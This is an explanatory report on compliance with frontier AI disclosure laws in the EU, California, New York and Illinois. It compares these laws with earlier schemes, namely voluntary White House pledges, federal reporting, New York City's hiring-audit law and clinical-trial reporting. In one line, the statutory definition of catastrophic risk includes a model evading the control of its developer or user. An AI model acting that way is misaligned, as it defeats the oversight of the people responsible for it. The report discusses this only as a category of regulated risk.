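# Compliance with and enforcement of frontier AI disclosure laws

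## What the disclosure laws require and what it means to comply

Frontier AI disclosure laws require companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models to tell the public, a regulator or both how they manage severe risks from those models. The European Union's duties began to apply on 2 August 2025 and California's on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that start in January 2027. None of the four requires government approval before a company releases a model. The American laws consist almost entirely of rules about who must write down what information and who gets to read it.

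A company can meet a duty of this sort and still give the regulator very little to use. Under California's law, for example, a company that has trained a frontier model but takes in $500 million a year or less must publish a report with every new model. According to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, the report must give the company's website, a way of contacting it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. It need not mention risk, so a company can comply by publishing roughly what a product page would contain.

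Larger companies must disclose much more, but making the required disclosures does not guarantee that anyone learns anything from them.

### Frontier developers, safety frameworks and model reports

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Each law defines the term by training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), revenue, or both. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, applies to anyone who has trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the important duties apply to this group.

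Europe's AI Act covers every provider of a general-purpose model, regardless of revenue. It adds heavier duties for models "with systemic risk", which any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), confirms that the amendments of July 2026 kept this threshold. California's threshold is ten times higher, so a model can be subject to Europe's heavier duties without being covered by SB 53.

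A safety framework is a developer's written policy on how it identifies, assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its models. The state laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

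The framework covers the company's frontier models in general. A model report covers one model and describes its capabilities, tests and risk assessment. Developers often call this report a system card, and the term in the state laws is "transparency report".

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its framework and follow it. Compliance therefore depends partly on whether the developer's conduct matches a document it wrote itself. The developer may revise that document, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

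### Publishing, filing and answering

The laws require companies to make some of the information public. In the American states, this means safety frameworks and model reports. In Europe, it means a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train a model, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 53*. The act's core articles on these models don't require providers to publish any other document, such as a risk assessment. The code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, adds its own commitments.

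Other information goes to a regulator in confidence. In California, large developers must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Frontier developers of any size must also report critical safety incidents, a defined class of serious events, to the same office. In Europe, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the systemic-risk test or after the provider learns that it will. The provider must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these companies.

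Developers disclose some information only on request, an approach the EU relies on heavily. A provider must keep technical documentation on a model's training, testing and evaluation results, and supply it to the AI Office and national authorities if they ask. A provider that receives no request can comply without disclosing the documentation to anyone. Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from these requirements.

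SB 53 contains no equivalent duty to answer. The closest provision in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires each large developer to name a contact person for official inquiries. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the state access on request to an independent auditor's report on each large developer, but only "with redactions". The developer must already send the state a redacted copy without being asked, so it is unclear what the right to request one adds.

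Publication is the only part of compliance that outsiders can observe directly. Anyone can check a company's website on the day it releases a model to see whether the report is there. The company may have redacted the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and why.

Outsiders cannot make the same check on confidential filings. California, New York and Illinois all exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public-records laws, and the AI Act binds European officials to confidentiality. Regulators' requests are even harder to observe. When no request is made public, outsiders cannot tell whether the regulator never asked or asked and received everything it asked for.

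Some aggregate figures will eventually become public. Starting in 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and governor an annual report of anonymised information about incidents. Similar reports start in 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. California's report must cover the incidents Cal OES has reviewed, but the office doesn't have to disclose how many internal-use summaries it received or who sent them.

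### The four laws side by side

| Law | In force | Who is covered | Who receives what | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties: 2 August 2025. Enforcement powers: 2 August 2026 | All providers of general-purpose models; extra duties above 10^25 operations (presumed systemic risk) | Public: training-content summary. Companies building on the model: documentation. Commission and AI Office: systemic-risk notifications, serious incidents, and technical documentation on request | European Commission, through the AI Office |
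| SB 53 (California) | 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers (above 10^26 operations); most duties only for large ones (revenue above $500 million) | Public: safety framework, model reports. Cal OES: incidents within 15 days, internal-use risk summaries | Attorney General, in court |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 1 January 2027 | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | Public: safety framework, model reports. Office in the Department of Financial Services: incidents within 72 hours, internal-use risk summaries, statement of ownership and contacts | Attorney General, in court; the office for missing or false statements |
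| Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Illinois) | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 | Same thresholds | Public: model reports, later also safety framework and redacted audit report. Illinois Emergency Management Agency: incidents within 72 hours (also to the Attorney General), internal-use risk summaries, statement of ownership and contacts | Attorney General, in court; the agency for missing or false statements |

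Several of these entries changed during 2026, so older summaries can mislead. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, written before New York's governor acted, describes a New York bill aimed at developers spending $100 million or more on compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That version uses California's compute and revenue thresholds instead.

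Illinois followed on 6 July, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the first state AI law to require independent audits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also places safety duties on developers of very large models, but the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

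### From duty to effect

A disclosure duty changes something only if several steps happen in order. First, the developer has to publish the document or send it to the right office by the deadline. This step, filing, is the easiest to count and the least informative.

Disclosures need useful content, but state law is permissive about what they contain. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" ten topics, from its thresholds for dangerous capabilities to the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). New York's wording is slightly firmer, requiring a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten. Neither law sets a maximum level of risk, so a framework with lax thresholds, candidly described, would seem to satisfy the duty to publish one.

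Somebody then has to check the document against other evidence, by testing the model, reading internal records or talking to staff. The laws differ most at this step. The European Commission can now request information, obtain access to models for evaluation and require corrective measures, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. In the year before those powers took effect, the AI Office received information from providers and held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues.

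A regulator needs enough staff to use its legal power to evaluate models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the EU AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

Illinois will require auditors to check compliance. Developers will pay the auditors, but may not make the fee depend on the result, and must let them read unredacted material. SB 53 does not require audits and relies on indirect checks instead. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, protects employees who report violations, and has Cal OES review the incident reports it receives. The act leaves existing legal remedies intact, so the Attorney General keeps any investigative powers that other California law provides.

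Last, when a check finds a fault, there has to be a consequence, such as a correction, a delayed release or a penalty. In all three states, the Attorney General must sue to obtain a penalty for a deficient framework or an unreported incident. Until a court rules, the claim that a company broke one of these duties is an allegation, even when the state's lawyers make it. SB 53's penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that skips its model report breaks the law but faces no fine under the act.

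The chain can break at any step. A government's legal power to obtain information is a *paper right* if it yields little that is new, complete or checked.

### Why a compliance rate needs a denominator

The obvious measure of compliance is the filing rate, the number of filings made on time divided by the number due. Journalists and regulators can often find the number made on time, but the number due is harder to establish.

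Suppose that Cal OES received twelve quarterly summaries in a year (an invented figure). The filing rate would be 100% if three companies each owed four summaries, but 50% if six companies did. An official who has only the summaries cannot tell which rate is correct.

It is hard for outsiders to tell which companies must file, because coverage depends on training compute, which the developer knows and others mostly have to estimate. SB 53 creates no public register of covered companies, but California's legislature told the state's Department of Technology, which must recommend updates to the definitions every year, to consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered.

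New York and Illinois will each publish a list of the large developers that have filed ownership and contact statements. The lists are useful because every company on them should also have a safety framework (in Illinois, from 2028). But they will omit companies that should have filed and did not, which are the ones a regulator most wants to find. On paper, Europe goes further. The Commission must publish a current list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secrets, and it can designate a model that the provider failed to notify it about.

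The number of model reports due is also hard to determine. A developer owes one for each new frontier model and for each "substantially modified" version of an old one, and under SB 53 the developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough. Summaries on internal use are due every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies. In California the developer only has to tell Cal OES the schedule in writing, while New York requires its office to agree to it. Any compliance rate calculated for California therefore depends partly on developers' own decisions about what they owe.

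Compliance is hardest to verify for incident reporting. A year with no reports could mean that nothing reportable happened, that the developer missed an incident, or that it noticed one and didn't report it. In California, the duty to report begins when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that looks less hard will owe fewer reports. Telling these possibilities apart requires evidence from outside the filing system, such as from a victim, a whistleblower or an independent investigator.

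### "Trust but verify"

SB 53 depends heavily on what companies choose to write, an approach that goes back to 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. That stricter California bill would have required annual third-party audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. Newsom wanted rules with a firmer empirical basis, and his veto led to an expert group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that SB 53, which Newsom signed, adopts key elements of the group's 2025 report.

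That report, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, first outlined the approach now known as "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing such laws, explains the reasoning. AI changes so fast that a government acting early may lock in rules that do not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. In both cases the government lacks evidence, and the companies hold much of the relevant expertise. The approach therefore lets companies design their own risk practices, requires them to disclose those practices and the evidence behind them, and empowers public bodies to verify the claims. Governments can later write better rules based on what everyone has learned.

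The law's defenders rely on some version of this. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandated transparency "the right starting point", arguing that detailed rules would fall behind such a fast-moving technology.

The argument is reasonable, but it depends on both trust and verification. California's trust-based requirements have been in force since January 2026, while much of the verification has yet to be established. The proposed audit requirement was lost when SB 1047 failed, and SB 53 did not replace it with a duty to answer questions. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept much of this. They write that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and they treat the question of which companies to cover as open. They are hardly hostile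 critics, since one member of their writing group now works at Cal OES and another at Anthropic, a frontier developer. Without verification, the evidence meant to guide the next round of rules will come mostly from the companies that those rules would bind.

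## Compliance before the frontier laws: pledges, federal reports and older disclosure rules

AI companies began promising governments that they would disclose safety information in July 2023, two years before Europe's duties applied. For about a year, the US federal government also required some of them to report to it. Disclosure laws outside frontier AI have been in force for longer, and researchers have measured compliance with two of them. Each of these schemes exposed a measurement problem that also affects SB 53 and the AI Act, though none closely matches either law.

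### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), protect unreleased model weights, share information about risks with governments and each other, and publish reports on what their models could do and how they had tested them. Breaking a promise carried no penalty. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

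Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what all 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the commitments' wording. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%, and the whole team then settled the rest. Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments were vague. It isn't obvious, for example, what a company must do to "protect children" or advance privacy.

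The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Some of the averages for individual commitments need careful reading. The companies scored highest, at 92%, on marking AI-generated audio and images, but half of them made no models of that kind and mostly got the points by default. All 16 got credit for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, then the federal body for testing advanced models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, and they earned it through agreements that let the institute test their models. Those agreements are evidence that the institute had access to the models, but not of what it learned.

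Every company published something about its models' capabilities, which also helps market them, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) received the point for reporting safety evaluations.

A single judgement can change these numbers substantially. Wang and colleagues give the average score for protecting model weights as 17% in one place and 23% in another, entirely because Palantir scores zero in the paper's text and full marks in its tables. Companies did poorly on this commitment by either figure, and at least ten of them scored zero.

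The scores measure how much evidence each company chose to publish, which may differ a good deal from how it behaved, so 53% is not a compliance rate. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, but seven of the eight commitments didn't oblige the companies to publish any, and a company with excellent security might reasonably keep quiet about it. Other scores were generous. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

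Companies' own accounts are no more reliable. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. Salesforce pointed to its rewards programme for people who find security flaws, without saying whether the programme covered its AI systems. The researchers rejected both claims. Anthropic did better, with a web page that lists each of its commitments next to what it has done about them. The page doesn't prove that Anthropic met its commitments, but it gives outsiders specific claims to check.

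The scores also do not show whether the pledges changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Wang and colleagues think the first group probably scored higher because its business practices already fitted the commitments better, rather than because it had two more months. Settling the question would require a record of what each company did before it signed, which the White House did not request. The White House also created no mechanism for monitoring what the companies did afterwards.

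Wider measures of openness show little sign of steady progress either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, though the 2025 edition used new questions and a different set of companies.

### The Seoul commitments and late model reports

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Nine had already signed the White House pledges. The newcomers included Mistral, Samsung, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Most of the commitments were as general as the White House pledges, but one had a deadline. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

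The filing rate can be calculated because the list of signatories was public and each owed one document. Four more companies signed after the summit, bringing the total to 20. In March 2025 the evaluation group METR counted 12 published frameworks, all from signatories, so about 60% had published within a month or so of the deadline. The count required a judgement about whether to include xAI's document, which was a draft. xAI said it would publish a revised version within three months, and it missed that date too.

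Reports on individual models were harder to count. OpenAI launched its "deep research" agent at the start of February 2025 and published the system card more than three weeks later. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model in March 2025 without a model report, then published a short one about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and said it would not publish a separate system card because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

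Whether any of this broke a promise is disputed. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google said it was meeting its commitments. The allegation remains unproven, and nobody had the authority to rule on it.

OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1 may well be right, because the White House commitments applied only to models more powerful than the existing frontier or, in the September 2023 version, than a company's own best model. But this limit also meant that OpenAI itself decided whether it owed a report.

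This record directly informed California's law, SB 53. Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote the study of the White House commitments, was also a lead writer of the expert report behind the law, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report concluded that the industry had not settled on norms for transparency and remained opaque in key areas, and it used this finding as part of its case for "trust but verify".

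### Federal reporting under the Defense Production Act

The first compulsory scheme came from Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. The order directed the Department of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, the most powerful models. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence.

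The order asked for more than SB 53 does in some respects. Companies had to report:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected the training process from attack;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, including tests for help with biological weapons and for finding and exploiting software flaws.

Anyone with a very large computer cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. Until the department set its own definitions, the reporting duty also covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a figure California later adopted. A lower threshold of 10^23 applied to models trained mainly on biological data.

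The federal order required companies to report planned training, so the government was supposed to learn of a large training run before it finished, and perhaps before it began, rather than at the model's release.

Very little is publicly known about what developers reported. In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers to report vital information, especially the results of safety tests, to the Department of Commerce. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security also ran a pilot survey that year. The government published neither the reports nor a list of the companies that had sent them. This may be only because the act makes such information confidential in most circumstances. As a result, nobody outside the government can say how many companies reported or whether anyone in government found a problem in what they sent.

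In September 2024 the bureau proposed a rule to make the scheme routine. Companies would have notified it every quarter of relevant work under way or planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent them questions, which they would have had to answer within 30 days. SB 53 imposes no such duty to answer. The bureau expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds, but the number that actually owed reports could have been much lower.

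The bureau never completed the rule. President Donald Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which removed the instruction that the reporting was based on. Three days later he ordered a review of the policies that agencies had adopted under it. The voluntary White House commitments remained in place, and for the rest of that winter and spring American developers were again subject only to their own promises.

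A year was too short for a fair test of the scheme, since few if any models had clearly passed 10^26 operations by the time it ended. The scheme's secrecy also made any test by outsiders impossible. A public count of reports due and received, without company names or technical content, would have posed little security risk and left some evidence of whether compulsory reporting worked.

### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

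Like the frontier laws, New York City's Local Law 144 relies on companies to publish documents about their own algorithms, though it does not address catastrophic risk. Since July 2023 it has applied to employers that use certain software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer must hire an independent auditor to test the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

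The audit compares how often the tool favours people of different sexes and races. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The women's selection rate is 0.4 and the men's is 0.5, so the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

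For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), a Cornell University team had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates in autumn 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a keen job-seeker might, and found 18 reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

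The researchers say the 95% did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how much weight their recruiters give to the score. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of the tool, and outsiders can't see how it decided.

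A missing audit therefore has many possible explanations. The employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may never have heard of the law. It may still be looking for an auditor, or may have posted the report where a student searching for half an hour couldn't find it. It may also have paid for an audit, disliked the result and kept it private. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public can't tell whether a missing document is a violation because it can't tell whether the law required one.

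The team wrote to employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One employer said that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. That is arguably a success for the law, but it looks like a violation to someone searching the employer's website. Another employer had posted an audit below a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool was not covered, so the count of compliant employers may include some that were not required to post anything.

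The published audits were probably not a fair sample either. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios fell below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have an incentive to withhold bad results, because the fine for one continuing violation of Local Law 144 is at most $547,500 a year, while a published audit with bad numbers could be used as evidence in a much larger discrimination case. These findings are what we'd expect if employers hid bad results, though they don't prove it.

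A longer search found more audits. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) reported finding 44 reports, covering 116 audits, by November 2024, after hundreds of hours of work over more than a year. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. According to an industry report, over 98% of those companies used software to track applicants, though much of that software may fall outside the law. The city keeps no central collection of the audits. Employers and auditors often posted a new report at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. One report disappeared, possibly in this way, before the team had archived it.

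The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection could in principle ask employers what tools they use, but it mostly waited for complaints. In January 2024 it said it had received none, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024). The employment lawyer Adam Klein told the Journal that without enforcement action employers "will probably ignore" the law.

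The state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, later examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors made test complaints about hiring tools to the city's public hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer it was about. The lack of complaints was therefore partly due to the hotline failing to pass them on.

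The department had also reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff looked at the same material and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the quality of the audit, the independence of the auditor and how the employer had posted the results. These are the auditors' judgments, not rulings against the companies. The department's review also could not have caught an employer that posted nothing, because the department had taken the 32 names from lists, compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had already posted audits.

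The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. That defence is weak because the department had barely looked for such evidence. Timko and Schmidt report that the department fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violators without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors found.

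City politics have since changed, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with more money, more staff, a new research division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm expects more aggressive enforcement and lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities. More staff will help the department find out which employers use covered tools, but job-seekers and researchers will still be unable to tell unless the city publishes that information.

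### Clinical-trial results

American law on clinical trials avoids much of this uncertainty. A 2007 statute requires the sponsors of many drug and medical device trials to report summary results on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of collecting the last data on the trial's main outcome. Detailed rules took effect in January 2017. Sponsors must also register each trial around the time it begins. This makes compliance far easier to measure, because when the results are due, the register already shows that the trial exists, who is responsible for it and when it was expected to finish.

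In a 2020 study in *The Lancet*, Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre of the University of Oxford used that register to calculate how often sponsors reported results that were due. Of 4,209 trials with results due, sponsors had reported 1,722 (41%) on time and 2,686 (64%) either on time or late. Companies did better than universities and other non-industry sponsors, and sponsors with many trials did better than those with few. The rate had not improved since mid-2018.

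These figures support a much firmer conclusion than New York's 5%. Most sponsors with results due missed the deadline. The law exempts certain early-stage trials and allows some sponsors to delay, which leaves some room for argument, but not enough to make 41% a good result. The researchers kept a public website that named each overdue trial and its sponsor.

The responsible federal agencies had the same information and did little with it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can seek fines of more than $10,000 a day from a sponsor that ignores a formal notice of non-compliance. It sent its first such notice in April 2021, to the drug company Acceleron, more than four years after the detailed rules took effect. By the end of 2024 it had sent only a handful and had announced no fines. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre thought the lack of enforcement probably explained the poor compliance. The pattern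 is consistent with this explanation, but their study can't prove it because there was no period of serious enforcement to compare.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, can withhold grants from those who fail to report trial results. In 2022 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services examined 72 trials that the NIH had funded or run. Those responsible had reported results on time for 35, late for 12 and not at all for 25. The NIH had taken limited action against those who reported late or not at all, and it had continued to fund new research by some who still owed results.

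## Europe's first year: who signed the code of practice and who refused

The European Commission could not fine companies for breaking the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models during the first year of those rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the period up to 2 August 2026 as a grace period in which providers could work with the AI Office to meet the standards. Providers had until August 2027 to bring models already on the market when the rules took effect into compliance.

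The first year gives some idea of what companies disclose when the law requires it but nobody can yet punish them for withholding it. Most large Western developers also signed a voluntary code, promising the regulator more than the law requires. Meta refused, and xAI signed one of the code's three chapters.

### What providers owe and who sees it

Two articles of the AI Act contain most of the duties for providers of general-purpose AI models. Article 53 applies to every provider (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*), and Article 55 adds duties for providers of the most advanced models (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*).

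| Duty | Which models | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a summary of the training content | All | The public |
| Keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results | All, except open-source models without systemic risk | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Document the model for companies that build products on it | All, except open-source models without systemic risk | Those companies |
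| Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law | All | No automatic recipient |
| Notify the regulator that a model has systemic risk | Systemic risk | Commission |
| Evaluate the model, then assess and reduce its systemic risks | Systemic risk | AI Office, on request |
| Report serious incidents | Systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Secure the model and its infrastructure against attack | Systemic risk | No automatic recipient |

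The duties that matter most for safety mainly require work such as red-teaming the model, and the act sets no routine deadline for sending the results to anyone.

Open-source developers are exempt from some obligations, but The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* points out that the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. A developer that releases such a model openly must meet every obligation in the table.

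### What signing the code does

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the duties began. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting. According to the Commission, the process involved more than 1,400 participants, and the drafters reviewed over 1,600 written submissions.

The code has three chapters. The transparency chapter includes a standard form for technical documentation, and the copyright chapter sets out what a copyright policy should contain. Both apply to all providers. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with systemic-risk models, and it has the largest effect on what the AI Office receives. A signatory with such a model promises to send the office, without being asked, its safety framework and, by the time the model goes on the market, a report on the model's risks and safeguards.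 It has to publish summaries of these documents only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so outsiders may see little of what the office gets.

The code is non-binding guidance on how providers can meet their obligations, according to a note by the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025). Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies. The act's text, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, lets providers of systemic-risk models "rely on" a code for this purpose until a harmonised European standard exists. A standard would carry more weight, because meeting it creates a legal presumption of compliance. Providers that use neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

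Signing also has practical benefits. The European Commission promises in its *General FAQ* that enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they follow the code. A company may leave out a chapter, but it then loses this benefit for the duties that chapter covers. It may also withdraw from the code at any time.

During the first year, the AI Office offered signatories another concession. If a company had signed but not yet implemented every commitment, the office would treat it as acting in good faith and would not reproach it for violating the act. This protected signatories less than it might seem, because the Commission couldn't fine companies outside the code that year either. The stronger incentive was more lenient treatment later. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories were expected to face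 less scrutiny and smaller fines. It also reported that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

### The signatories

The first list of signatories, published on 1 August 2025, had some 26 companies, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has a shorter list, with 21 full signatories and xAI. At least one company, Accexible, was on an earlier version of the Commission's list but is not on this one. Some companies may have withdrawn, but mergers or corrections could also explain the drop.

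| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI; also Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, Writer, Pleias, Bria AI, Almawave, Fastweb, Domyn, Dweve, LINAGORA, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Well-known developers not on the list | Meta, Nvidia, Midjourney; in China, Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Tencent |

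The list shows that most of the companies whose models Europeans use signed the code, but the sign-up rate is unknown because nobody has published a register of all the providers that the act covers. The safety chapter also applies to fewer companies than the number of signatures suggests, because many of the smaller signatories have no systemic-risk model.

The absence of Chinese signatories matters more now than when the code came out, because some Chinese open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) are now only months behind the best American ones. The act applies to foreign companies that offer models in the EU, so these developers have the same legal duties as everyone else, but the AI Office has less reason to expect them to volunteer information.

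xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced its decision on 31 July 2025. As Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) explains, the two chapters it left out are the ones that apply to every provider. Outlook Business (2025) reported that xAI considered the rules on transparency and copyright harmful. It had therefore accepted the chapter with the heaviest commitments and refused the lighter ones. That makes sense if its worry was about revealing training data, or about copyright lawsuits, rather than about the cost of compliance. xAI still has to meet the act's transparency and copyright duties, and must show the Commission by some other means that it does.

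### Meta's refusal

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote on LinkedIn that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He objected that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and that some of its measures, which he did not name, went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*).

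Kaplan also had an economic objection. City AM's *Meta* quotes his warning that the overreach would "throttle" the development and release of frontier models in Europe and "stunt" European companies that wanted to build on them. He said other businesses shared this concern. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that the heads of some of Europe's largest firms had asked earlier that month for a two-year pause in implementing the act. Google's Kent Walker said that the code risked "slowing down Europe's development and deployment of AI", but Google signed it.

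In response to Meta's refusal, EU sources told TechInformed that companies could choose whether to sign, but that those that didn't would have to demonstrate compliance in another way. Officials also said that non-signatories might face more scrutiny, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in BABL AI's *Meta Refuses to Sign EU’s AI Code, Citing Legal Overreach* (2025).

The European Commission and Kaplan disagree about whether the code goes beyond the act. The Commission maintains that it stays within the act and neither creates nor extends obligations. This seems legally right, because a company that doesn't sign owes nothing under the code. Kaplan's complaint has more force in practice. The Commission expects a non-signer to explain how its own measures satisfy the act, and suggests a "gap analysis" that compares them with the measures in the code. If the AI Office asks about every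 gap, it will be using the code to judge even companies that rejected it.

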